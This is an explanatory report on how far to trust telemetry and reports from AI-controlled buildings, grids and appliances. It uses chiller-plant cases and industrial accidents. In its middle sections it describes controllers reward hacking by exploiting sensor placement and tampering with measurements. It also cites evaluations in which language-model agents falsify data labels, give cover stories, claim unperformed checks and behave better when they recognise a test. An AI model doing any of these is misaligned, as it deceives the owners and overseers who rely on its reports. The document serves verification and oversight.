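# Trusting self-reported telemetry from AI-controlled physical systems

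## Telemetry, controllers and the ways a report can be wrong

Telemetry is the stream of readings and status messages that equipment sends automatically to the people who supervise it. An office building sends room temperatures, fan speeds and alarms, and a home battery sends its state of charge. Most such equipment runs under a controller, which is software that reads the sensors and adjusts the equipment. Its purpose is usually to hold some quantity at a chosen value, called the setpoint, such as 21 °C in a heated room. Many controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote. Others learn from data, or use a model of the building or plant to search for the cheapest way to run it, and vendors sell both of these as artificial intelligence.

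The controller often also produces the figures by which people judge it. A self-report is a figure about a system's performance that passes through the controller or its maker before anyone else sees it. A self-report that differs from the physical facts is a misreport, whether the cause is fraud or a loose wire. People use these figures to make decisions about money and safety. An owner may renew a contract because a monthly summary shows savings, and an operator may leave a pump running because the screen shows a half-full tank.

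### From a sensor to a monthly report

A thermistor on an office wall measures temperature using a component whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. A local controller, a small computer close to the equipment, converts that resistance into degrees and opens or closes a damper accordingly. A supervisory system, called a building management system, gathers the readings from all the local controllers and shows them to the operators. A database, known in industry as a historian, stores the readings. Once a month, another program reads the database and produces a page for the owner, with a line such as "rooms within limits for 97% of occupied hours".

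The number can change at each of these steps without anyone intending it. Suppose the owner has promised tenants 21 to 23 °C, and the air at a desk by the window is at 23.8 °C. The thermistor is on a cooler inside wall and registers 23.3. The local controller still applies a correction of minus 0.4 that a technician entered for a previous sensor, so it passes on 22.9. To save space, the database stores a new value only when the reading has moved by half a degree, and its last entry was 22.6. The monthly program reads 22.6 and counts the hour as within limits, even though the air at the desk is too warm. If the network had been down, the program might have copied the previous hour's value or dropped the hour from the count, and either choice would also have changed the 97%.

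Labels can also make a report wrong. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes building systems that record thousands of points under cryptic, vendor-specific names, with much of the accompanying information missing. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) If a point carries the wrong room's name, the report will describe the wrong room even if every later step works perfectly.

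*Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive controller that ran the heating and cooling of two floors of a four-storey office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California for 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The controller forecasts the building's behaviour over the next 24 hours and picks the cheapest plan that keeps rooms comfortable. Each building system had its own interface, so the team wrote separate software to collect data from each one. The controller reads the collected data from a central database and writes setpoints back to the building management system. During those years the team had to switch to a different source for the electricity use of plugged-in equipment and to a different weather service, so two inputs changed origin even though nobody had touched a sensor.

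In March 2025, compressor alarms of unknown origin had left one of the building's rooftop cooling units with no working compressor. The control signals for those compressors were at 100%, but their actual speed was 0%. A control signal records what the controller has ordered, so a reader who mistook it for what the machine was doing would conclude that the unit was cooling at full power. Commands and measurements are stored in the same databases, often under similar names.

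### Measured, inferred and calculated figures

The figures in a monthly report vary widely in reliability. A temperature is measured directly by an instrument, and anyone with a second instrument can check it in a minute.

Occupancy is usually inferred. Software estimates whether anybody is in a room from motion detectors and from carbon dioxide sensors, which respond to breath. Software also infers a battery's state of charge from voltage, current and temperature, because no gauge inside the cell shows the remaining energy. An inferred figure can be wrong even when every sensor works, because the error may lie in the rule that combines their readings. Some occupancy figures involve hardly any inference. The Berkeley building counts as occupied from 5 a.m. to 10 p.m. on weekdays, a schedule that Zanetti and colleagues note can differ from actual occupancy.

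Energy saved belongs to neither group, because it is a subtraction in which one term never happened:

energy saved = baseline − metered use

The baseline is an estimate of how much energy the building would have used without the controller's action. If the baseline is 100 megawatt-hours and the meter shows 70, the reported saving is 30. But if the building would have used only 90, the true saving is 20, and the report overstates it by half even though the meter was exact. Baselines also change over time. In the Berkeley tests of 2020, the controller used about 40% less energy than the hand-written rules it replaced. The building's staff then used what they had learned from those tests to improve the rules, including by adding occupancy schedules. The team measured the 45% saving it found in 2023–24 against the improved rules, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

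One sentence of a sales report can contain all three kinds. According to *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), an article in the Australian trade magazine Climate Control News, the company R-Zero found that monitored zones in hospital offices were empty enough to go into standby about two-thirds of the time. It achieved roughly 30% HVAC energy savings within 60 days, with 99% "temperature satisfaction". The two-thirds is inferred and the 30% is calculated. The 99% may be measured, but the article does not define it, and it could mean readings within limits or occupants' answers to a question. The three numbers warrant different levels of trust even if the company reported them all honestly.

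### Four causes of a misreport

Faults are the usual cause of wrong reports. Sensors drift, wires come loose and software keeps using assumptions that are no longer true. When a wildfire near Berkeley led operators to close the outside-air dampers completely, the predictive controller kept planning as if outside air were available. According to an older federal research agenda quoted in *AI for Building Systems Innovation (AIBSI) Program*, a page from NIST, the US measurement institute, building systems almost never reach their design efficiency and typically get worse with time. Faults can also be catastrophic. The Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri overflowed in 2005 while its level sensors read low.

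A report may be wrong because an outsider has interfered with the system. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, its model or the software around it to produce wrong outcomes or get past safety measures. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment.) If the system uses a language model, text from outside, such as a manual or a work order, can also contain instructions that steer its output. Neubauer and colleagues found few building designs that guard against this.

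A manufacturer can design a product to misreport its performance. In the famous case, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced emissions only during them. Hardware or software that makes a product perform better under test than in use is legally called a defeat device, and appliance law calls the practice circumvention. Milder forms can be legal. For example, a vendor can influence the result before the controller does anything by choosing which hours count as occupied or which past year serves as the baseline.

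The controller's own optimisation is the newest and least familiar cause. A controller that learns or searches tries to improve a score calculated from readings. If an action improves a reading without improving the condition it represents, the controller may settle on that action even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call it measurement tampering when an AI system manipulates its measurements so that results look good when they are not. This did not happen at Berkeley, but the July 2025 tests there show how an optimiser's settings can make an accurate figure misleading. The team had not retuned the controller for new electricity prices, so it gave slightly less weight to the temperature limits than in earlier tests. This lowered energy use, as did mild weather. The meter was accurate and the building stayed comfortable, but it would have been wrong to attribute the whole drop to better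 control.

A discrepancy in a report can be detected without knowing its cause. A thermometer on the desk by the window, with no connection to the building's network, will show 23.8 °C against the reported 22.6 °C whether a technician, an intruder, a vendor or a learned policy caused the mismatch. This 1.2 °C gap is the residual, the difference between a reported value and the value that other readings or physical laws imply. The cause does affect how to look for a discrepancy, because a defeat device or an optimiser may behave well exactly when someone is checking, while a drifting sensor is just as wrong during an inspection as at any other time.

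The response to a wrong report depends on its cause. A fault needs a repair, an intrusion is a matter for the police, and a designed misreport is one for a regulator or a court. A learned misreport raises the question of who should have foreseen it, which has no settled answer in buildings. Zanetti and colleagues point out that companies supplying building analytics have traditionally monitored equipment without operating it. Once their software controls the equipment, they take on operational risk, and the industry has no clear liability model for this. An owner who waits to establish blame before acting on a residual could wait a long time.

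### What AI controls now

The agencies' guidance sorts AI by its distance from the machinery, using the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels. The last column below, added here, shows where the office temperature would be at each stage.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists | The office temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting large deviations | Resistance of the thermistor |
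| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a safe state | Degrees, after any correction |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | A number on the operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and historians | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | An entry in the database |
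| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models for office workflows; joint analysis of plant and business data | A line in the monthly report |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data that has left the plant. When a language model writes the owner's summary, the summary therefore includes any changes made to the numbers at lower levels, and the model can add its own. CISA warns that language models may fabricate plausible but false data, and says they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

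Products for buildings had moved well past that advice by late 2026. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) describes a platform whose "control agents" act directly on equipment. Each customer decides whether an agent must ask for approval or may act alone, and can override the agent or roll back its changes. The platform also sends facilities teams a daily briefing and checks whether each action achieved its goal. R-Zero's platform finds waste, recommends a fix and measures the result, and it can adjust ventilation automatically. Honeywell's Forge Cognition, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), autonomously coordinates actions across existing building systems, with a pilot under way at an NVIDIA campus. Willow and R-Zero each evaluate the changes their own software makes and report the results to the customer.

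It is harder to say how much of this runs without a person. The Willow article gives a number of countries, but not the number of buildings where agents act alone. There is much less research evidence than marketing. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in HVAC, published up to March 2026, and found four pilots and no sustained operation. Only one programme had put a language model in charge of setpoints in a real office, for about seven and a half weeks. Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that journals lag behind practice, so the products may well be ahead of the papers. Older machine learning and predictive control remain more widely adopted, and these do run unattended. At Berkeley, the team let the controller run without intervening for most of the July 2025 test and received no complaints from occupants.

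The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes the largest deployment among these sources, in which AI automatically manages more than 1.5 million heating, ventilation and cooling devices in response to market conditions. The devices are spread across 250,000 buildings in eight European countries. Together they can offer the grid 2 gigawatts of demand response, meaning electricity use that can shift when supply is tight, or about 1.3 kilowatts per device. Visiting every building to check whether the heating went down is impractical, so the grid operator, or whoever pays for the response, depends on meters or on the platform's own account.

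In grid control rooms, AI mostly advises operators. The US research institute EPRI (2026) offers a tool that sorts alarms and answers operators' questions in plain English. *Enline* (2026), from the European industry association Eurelectric, presents an agent that runs a control room's analysis programs and briefs operators on the results. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes how Britain's system operator is working with a project of Google's parent company to bring AI into decisions about which power stations run. In these cases a trained person receives the report and makes the decision, which is safer than an agent acting alone, but that person may never notice an alarm that the software ranks too low. The IEA notes that security rules for grid equipment restrict the use of AI in real-time control, although AI already helps to make real-time decisions about batteries. Most successes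 in the energy sector so far are individual cases.

Appliances are less well documented. EDNA, an international group that advises governments on connected devices, describes large household appliances that can raise or lower their power use as the grid requires. They need a network connection and a controller to do this, though the controller need not be AI. The manufacturer's server often receives the data first, and the household sees what the app displays.

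### The order of work

Anyone deciding how far to believe self-reported figures should settle early whether controllers really do learn to misreport, because the answer determines how suspicious the checks need to be. The next step is to trace each reported number back to its instrument, to find out whether it was measured or estimated. The most important numbers then need an independent meter, whose readings neither the controller nor its supplier can change or select. Once trustworthy meter data is available, claimed savings can be assessed using established measurement and verification practice, which includes rules for choosing a baseline.

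Those checks can still miss a system that performs well only when observed, so owners also need tests that the system cannot distinguish from normal operation. Where a wrong reading could injure someone, more than one sensor is needed, and the sensors have to be chosen so that a single event will not disable them all. Comparing reports with physical laws and with each other takes few resources and can be done continuously, so it catches what happens between tests. Records and audits help ensure that the people doing the checking are honest. Owners do best to decide in advance what to do when the report and the meter disagree, including when to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation, which the agencies advise them to be able to do.

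## Whether an AI controller learns to misreport

Simple arithmetic explains how a controller's own optimisation can lead to a misreport. Let T be the average temperature of a room, M the reading on its only thermostat, and e the difference between the two:

M = T + e

Suppose the supplier scores the controller on M. The score depends only on the sum of T and e, so lowering e by one degree improves it exactly as much as lowering T by one degree. If the controller can influence both, it will favour whichever is easier to change.

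Suppose an office has reached 27 °C on a summer afternoon. Its controller earns ten points for every hour in which the thermostat reads 23 °C or less, and loses one point for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. One of the office's two vents blows onto the corner where the thermostat hangs. Cooling the whole room to 23 °C takes 4 kilowatt-hours and scores 10 − 4 = 6. Cooling only the corner takes 1 kilowatt-hour and scores 10 − 1 = 9. With only the corner vent running, the thermostat reads 23 °C but the room averages 26 °C, so e is −3. The thermostat and electricity meter both work correctly, yet the monthly report shows full comfort at a quarter of the energy needed to cool the whole room.

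Controllers can find such a solution through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the method with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the temperature is within 2 °F of the target and nothing otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and gradually settles on whatever earns more points. That example treats the temperature reading as the room's actual temperature. In the office with two vents, the two differ, and some early random trials would use only the corner vent and score 9. A controller that plans with a model of the building, like the one at Berkeley, would find this solution only if its model represented the corner separately.

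The problem goes away if no available action changes e, as in a room with one vent and well-mixed air, or if changing e carries a larger penalty than cooling the room. If the score also required 23 °C on a second thermometer by the window, the corner plan would score −1 instead of 9.

An AI controller can learn to raise its training score without achieving the intended goal, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, in which a score is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. Most practical scores are hackable to some degree. One of the book's examples is a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. The book advises engineers to log the real measure of success separately from the training score.

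### Whether misreporting takes intent

In the corner vent case, the controller has only learned that one setting scores better than another. It stores no representation of the room actually being warm, so its behavior involves no intent.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the narrower term "measurement tampering" for systems that manipulate several measurements at once. An AI controlling an office's temperature, for example, would have to make the thermostat, the window thermometer and the count of complaints all look right while the room stayed warm. The definition does not mention intent, and a blind search could in principle find such a combination by accident. But each extra measurement that has to agree makes an accident less likely, so successful tampering with many of them would suggest that the system can predict how people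 will check it.

A language-model agent can also misreport its own work, for instance by writing that it checked forty sensors when it checked twenty-five. This may be a mistake, a guess or a lie, and only a lie requires the model to hold information that contradicts what it writes. In practice, the line between them is unclear. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to go along with system prompts asking it to assert claims it knew to be false. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a business gives a model, so the vendor could be the one who intended a false building summary.

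### Simulated robots and real chillers

Small learned controllers exploit sensor errors when researchers make it possible. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes simulated robots whose reward included a modelled sensor fault. One, a legged robot called Ant, normally earns its reward mainly by moving forward. The researchers added a fault based on real failures of motion sensors in legged robots. Above a certain speed, a hard enough impact added a bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learning algorithm trained with this fault did worse on the original measure than a learner that never received the bonus. These robots have no language and no concept of an overseer. However, the researchers added the bonus and chose its size, so the experiment doesn't show how often real equipment has faults that can be exploited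 this way.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind and Google built with Trane, a building-systems company. It ran the chillers, which cool the water that carries heat out of a building, at a university campus and a commercial complex. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings and discarded those it predicted would break any of 24 limits on sensor readings. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In three-month trials, it used about 9% less energy at one site and about 13% less at the other than Trane's hand-written rules did.

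One limit required the water in the shared supply pipe to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), as measured by a sensor there. Each chiller regulated its own water using a separate sensor, which sometimes read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor. A chiller set to 45 °F then produced water that measured 43 °F at the pipe sensor, colder than necessary. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the pipe sensor read exactly 45 °F.

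Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements their controller discovered. They attribute the gap to miscalibration but don't say which sensor was wrong. If the chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high, the water was at 45 °F and the controller had stopped a waste of energy. If the pipe's sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F, above the managers' limit, while the records showed full compliance. Part of the gap may also have been a real temperature difference, since the sensors sat at slightly different points. The controller would have acted the same way in every case. It could learn to correct a chiller's sensor by comparing it with the pipe's sensor, but its objective gave it no reason to check the pipe's sensor, which was the one the limit applied to.

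The comfort result at these sites also depends on such readings. Luo and colleagues report that occupants stayed as comfortable as before because the controller respected the managers' limits. But if a sensor had drifted, the controller could have broken a limit and still appeared to respect it. Faulty readings were common in the plant's data, and the team had to repair or drop values from stuck sensors, sudden jumps and physically implausible values before training.

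Chance partly determines when a learner starts to exploit its score. *SimHack* (2026) examined 325 training runs on coding problems, using 33 training recipes. The initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when detectable cheating would begin, because the recipe and random variation also affected the timing. For example, cheating began sooner with more attempts per problem. Coding is very different from cooling, but the chiller controller also kept learning after installation, retraining every day and trying promising but uncertain settings about 5% of the time. A clean test at commissioning is therefore weak evidence about the same controller six months later.

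No published study of a learned heating or cooling controller appears to describe one inventing or altering telemetry. In the nearest case, the chiller plants, the controller changed no sensor or record. There is no well-known case involving an AI grid or appliance controller either, but this claim is weaker because it does not rest on a systematic search of incident reports. A real case might also be hard to recognise. Luo and colleagues could describe the 47 °F setting because the plant had two sensors on the same water and the team was comparing the controller's decisions with the old rules' decisions, yet they still classed it as an efficiency gain.

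### Controllers that cannot reach their meters

Most building controllers, however, are narrow optimisers that choose setpoints. They have no access to the meter or the database and no concept of a report. The chiller controller is one of them. At one of the two sites it could set twelve things, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps and cooling towers running, but none changed a sensor's calibration or a stored reading. The building management system checked each command before passing it on, and both DeepMind's team and the building-system provider could return the plant to the old rules at any time.

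This reply is right about fabricated records. An optimiser that can only send setpoints can't edit last month's energy data, no matter how much that would raise its score.

It does not deal with the conditions around the sensor. Setting a chiller to 47 °F was an ordinary, permitted command, and so is opening a vent near a thermostat. A controller whose job is to change a room's temperature can also change what the thermostat registers. Safeguards that use the same readings have the same weakness. An automatic cut-out removed the chiller controller's control of the plant if it broke a limit by too much, but such a cut-out cannot respond to an error in the sensor that triggers it.

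Some controllers have no energy meter in their score at all. *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a room controller whose commands run from −1 (heating off) to 1 (full heating), and which calculates energy use from its own command:

energy counted = (command + 1) ÷ 2 × maximum heating power

A command of 0 counts as half the maximum heat, whether the radiator delivers that much or a jammed valve lets nothing through, so the controller can't gain anything from a false meter reading. But anyone who reported this figure as energy use would be reporting what the controller ordered, which may differ from what the radiator delivered. The compressors at Berkeley, for example, stood still under a 100% signal.

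The comfort score can also rely on a temperature measured in the wrong place. In *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020), the controller earns comfort points when the supply air, which the central unit sends out, is close to the building's average preferred temperature. A sunny room can be several degrees warmer than the supply air, and the controller would lose no points for leaving it hot. The energy score measures savings relative to the earlier rule-based controller, so any unintentional error in that comparison also becomes part of what the controller learns to maximize.

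The engineer's reply is weakest for language-model agents, because an agent that writes the owner's monthly summary can misstate a meter reading without tampering with the meter.

### The 2023 tampering benchmarks

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether tampering could be detected by using what a model has learned about the situation. They built four text datasets in which each example had several measurements and a true answer that the detector could not see during training. They wrote the tampering into the examples, and no model had learned to tamper.

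Each dataset has two parts. In the trusted part, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted part includes "fake positives", examples where all the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. In a building, the trusted part would correspond to the first weeks after installation, when engineers understand every action and check every reading. The untrusted part would correspond to the years of ordinary operation that follow.

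The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signals inside it that separated real successes from fake ones. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. They used a model trained on the true answers as a ceiling.

| Dataset | What the measurements were | What the detector had to judge | Result |
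|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of a simulated vault | Whether the diamond was still inside after a short program ran | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | Whether a fictional AI would meet its profit target | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
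| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Whether the original text met a certain condition | Two methods beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests of a program | Whether the program was correct | The simple baselines did better than the new methods |

The paper's discussion of results puts the four methods well short of the ceiling on the first dataset, but its summary table describes them as close to it. The best method on the stories learned from examples in which the measurements disagreed, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of something like tampering. This helps only if failed tampering attempts leave traces, and in two of the four datasets they left no strong ones. No method came near the ceiling on the function dataset, which is the closest of the four to real engineering work.

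Roger and colleagues expected tampering to become a problem once models were more capable than those of 2023. Recent models produce false reports during ordinary tasks, so evaluators no longer have to write their own.

### False accounts by language-model agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, describes a test of whether models disclose that a tool is unavailable. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed to mention this in its final answer 77.8% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra 1.6% of the time. A building agent would face the same situation if it had to write a monthly summary while one of its sensors was dead.

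OpenAI also tested models on coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty, and looked for false statements about completed actions, checks and available tools. Sol made these statements four times as often as Astra. Because OpenAI chose the tasks for this purpose, it does not expect the rates to match those in everyday use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI reports, ran the test closest to falsifying telemetry. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. However, Astra gave a cover story for some of its false labels, and it answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims to a human or withholding corrections.

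OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff better reflects ordinary work. An automated monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.62% of Astra's replayed tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, including overstated confidence and claims of success. The monitor raised serious flags on only 0.063% of Astra's tasks and 0.135% of Sol's, and the examples OpenAI gives for Astra concern unauthorised actions such as using a secret access key.

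Results are much worse when an agent has to account for many items. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on reviewing collections of code or documents, and compared each final report with a log of the agent's actions. In two-thirds of runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So a little over half of all runs gave the user an incomplete review without warning. In these runs, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. Dividing the work among subagents increased coverage but did not fix the misleading reports.

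A monthly building report is more like this file review than like the broken search tool. It may draw on thousands of points, and the owner cannot easily see which of them the agent read.

Anthropic's results also show large differences between models. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an account of the same card, describes recurring failures by the related Mythos 5 in a set of 886 real internal sessions. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

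Some of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts.

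*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. In other tests, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grading software of false alarms.

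### From coding tasks to buildings

The coding results are most relevant to the parts of a building system that produce written reports. If a vendor uses a general-purpose language model to draft summaries or log completed maintenance, the owner is relying on the kind of model these evaluators tested, for a similar task. It is reasonable to expect undisclosed gaps in the model's reports until someone has checked those reports against the underlying records.

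These percentages can't be assumed to hold for building agents, which work with different tools and instructions. Rates also vary between models. Sol and Astra come from the same company, but their failure rates on the broken search tool differ by a factor of almost fifty. A vendor could switch models overnight, and the rate would change too. Apollo's result suggests a simple precaution, stating in the agent's instructions what harm a wrong figure would do, but nobody seems to have tested this in a building.

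Coding results provide little evidence about predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers, which still do most automatic control and don't write accounts of their work. The chiller plants are better evidence for these controllers. The two sites show that a controller can exploit a faulty sensor even when competent engineers are in charge and the controller has no access to its records and no capacity to deceive anyone. Two sites are too few to establish how often this happens.

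An owner can ask the supplier which readings enter the controller's score, and which commands could improve those readings without improving conditions in the rooms. If the score depends on a single thermostat near a vent, that thermostat needs an independent check even if the supplier is honest. If a language model writes the summary, the owner can ask for the system's own log of the points the agent read, instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did.

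## Tracing each reported number to its instrument

The owner first traces each figure in the report to the instrument that produced it, though some figures will turn out to have none. For each figure, the owner records the instrument, whether the figure shows a command or a physical state, what software altered it on the way, who can change its scaling, and when someone last calibrated the instrument. Scaling is the arithmetic that turns an instrument's raw signal into degrees, litres or kilowatts. Calibration means comparing the instrument with a trusted reference and correcting it.

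Tracing each reported number to its instrument is tedious, and busy plants skip it. Two industrial accidents, neither involving AI, show how badly a figure of unknown origin can mislead even trained people working a short walk from the equipment.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

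A light in the control room indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had added the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not detect that failure.

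Other instruments pointed to the leak. The pipe below the valve reached 285 °F (141 °C), and under one of the plant's written procedures, 200 °F (93 °C) was a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe often ran hot because some valve leaked slightly. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of just over 200 °F and attributed the higher one to leftover heat.

The operators also misinterpreted an instrument that was working. They judged how much water the reactor held from a gauge that measured only the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water into that tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. Fearing that the system was too full, the operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if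 they had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task II.D* required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room. A valve's position is better evidence than the command sent to it, but it does not prove whether anything is flowing. During the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the generators for eight minutes. EPRI evaluated a more direct method for relief valves, in which sensors on the outside of the valve or nearby pipe detect the noise of escaping steam.

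Position lights can also be wrong because of faults in the sensor, the wiring or the display, and some of these faults went unnoticed for a long time. The US Department of Energy's *Checking Remote Position Indicators* (1993) tells staff to verify a valve's position at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it.

An AI controller's command may exist in several versions. At the chiller plants run by DeepMind's controller, the building management system could change a command before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues also mention that the software for turning the controller's choices into raw commands changed several times during the experiment. A database entry labelled "valve command" could therefore be the command the controller issued or the one the motor received, and neither is the valve's actual position.

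### The level reading at Texas City

The operators at Three Mile Island mistook a command for a state, whereas those at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 had an instrument that measured a physical state, the liquid level in a tower, but was wrong by 46 metres. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US board that investigates chemical accidents, describes the morning of 23 March. Operators were restarting the 52-metre tower, which separates light and heavy liquids. They pumped flammable liquid in for over three hours while almost none came out. The tower overflowed, and the liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

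The level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower.

| Time | Reading on the screen | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, end of filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell because of the way the instrument worked. It sensed how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body. As liquid rises along such a body the lift increases, but once the body is fully covered, more liquid on top adds nothing. The lift then depends only on the liquid's density, and this liquid was getting lighter as a furnace heated it. In CSB's tests, the covered instrument read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At the temperature in the base of the tower when it overflowed, the liquid was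 about 0.55 times as dense as water:

0.55 ÷ 0.705 = 0.78

That is the 78% shown on the screen at 1:04. During the last hours of the startup, the level gauge was in effect roughly measuring temperature.

The operator at the control board found the reading plausible because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A second, separate alarm should have sounded at about 78%, and he took its silence as confirmation. Its parts were worn and misaligned, and the operators did not know the level at which it was meant to sound. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years. The outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving the tower, but a flow reading suggested that some 4,100 barrels a day were, and each wrong indication made the others easier to believe.

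An owner who had traced the level reading beforehand would have found problems under almost every heading. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower held a different liquid, and was kept in an engineer's office, where the technicians who calibrated the instrument did not normally see it. Operators had reported the instrument as inaccurate, and supervisors had put off the repair until after the startup. Operators had also filled the tower above the instrument's range in 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one. The owner's sheet should also list that range, because a gauge that stops at 2.7 metres can't show whether the level is 3 metres or 30.

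The paperwork was no more reliable than the gauge. A supervisor stopped the pre-startup instrument checks for lack of time, then initialled the form to say they were complete. The maintenance software let staff close a job even if nobody had done the work. A date in the "last calibrated" column is therefore weak evidence of calibration without the readings the technician took before and after the adjustment.

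Even a real test can miss a fault. The drum that caught the tower's overflow had a high-level alarm that technicians tested every six months, commonly by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm did not sound on the day of the explosion, and investigators later found a hole in the float. Pushing the float up showed that the switch worked, but not that the float would rise with the liquid. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid instead. Likewise, warming a building's thermometer tests the sensor itself, which typing a test value into the software does not do.

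CSB traces the disaster to many causes besides the instruments, including budget cuts, thin staffing, poor training and a board operator who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. A reliable level gauge would not have fixed those problems, but tired people with little help rely more on what the screen shows.

### Six figures from a chilled-water plant

Suppose an AI controller runs the plant that supplies cold water to a large office building. It sets the valves, pumps and chiller temperatures, and each week the owner receives a page with six numbers. A filled-in sheet for the plant might look like this.

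| Reported figure | Instrument | What it shows | What software does to it | Who can change the scaling | Last calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position, 60% open | None; it is the controller's order to the valve motor | Command | The building system may limit the order | Controls contractor | Never compared with the valve |
| Supply temperature, 7.0 °C | Sensor in the shared supply pipe | Physical state at one point | Adds a stored correction | Building technician | Three years ago |
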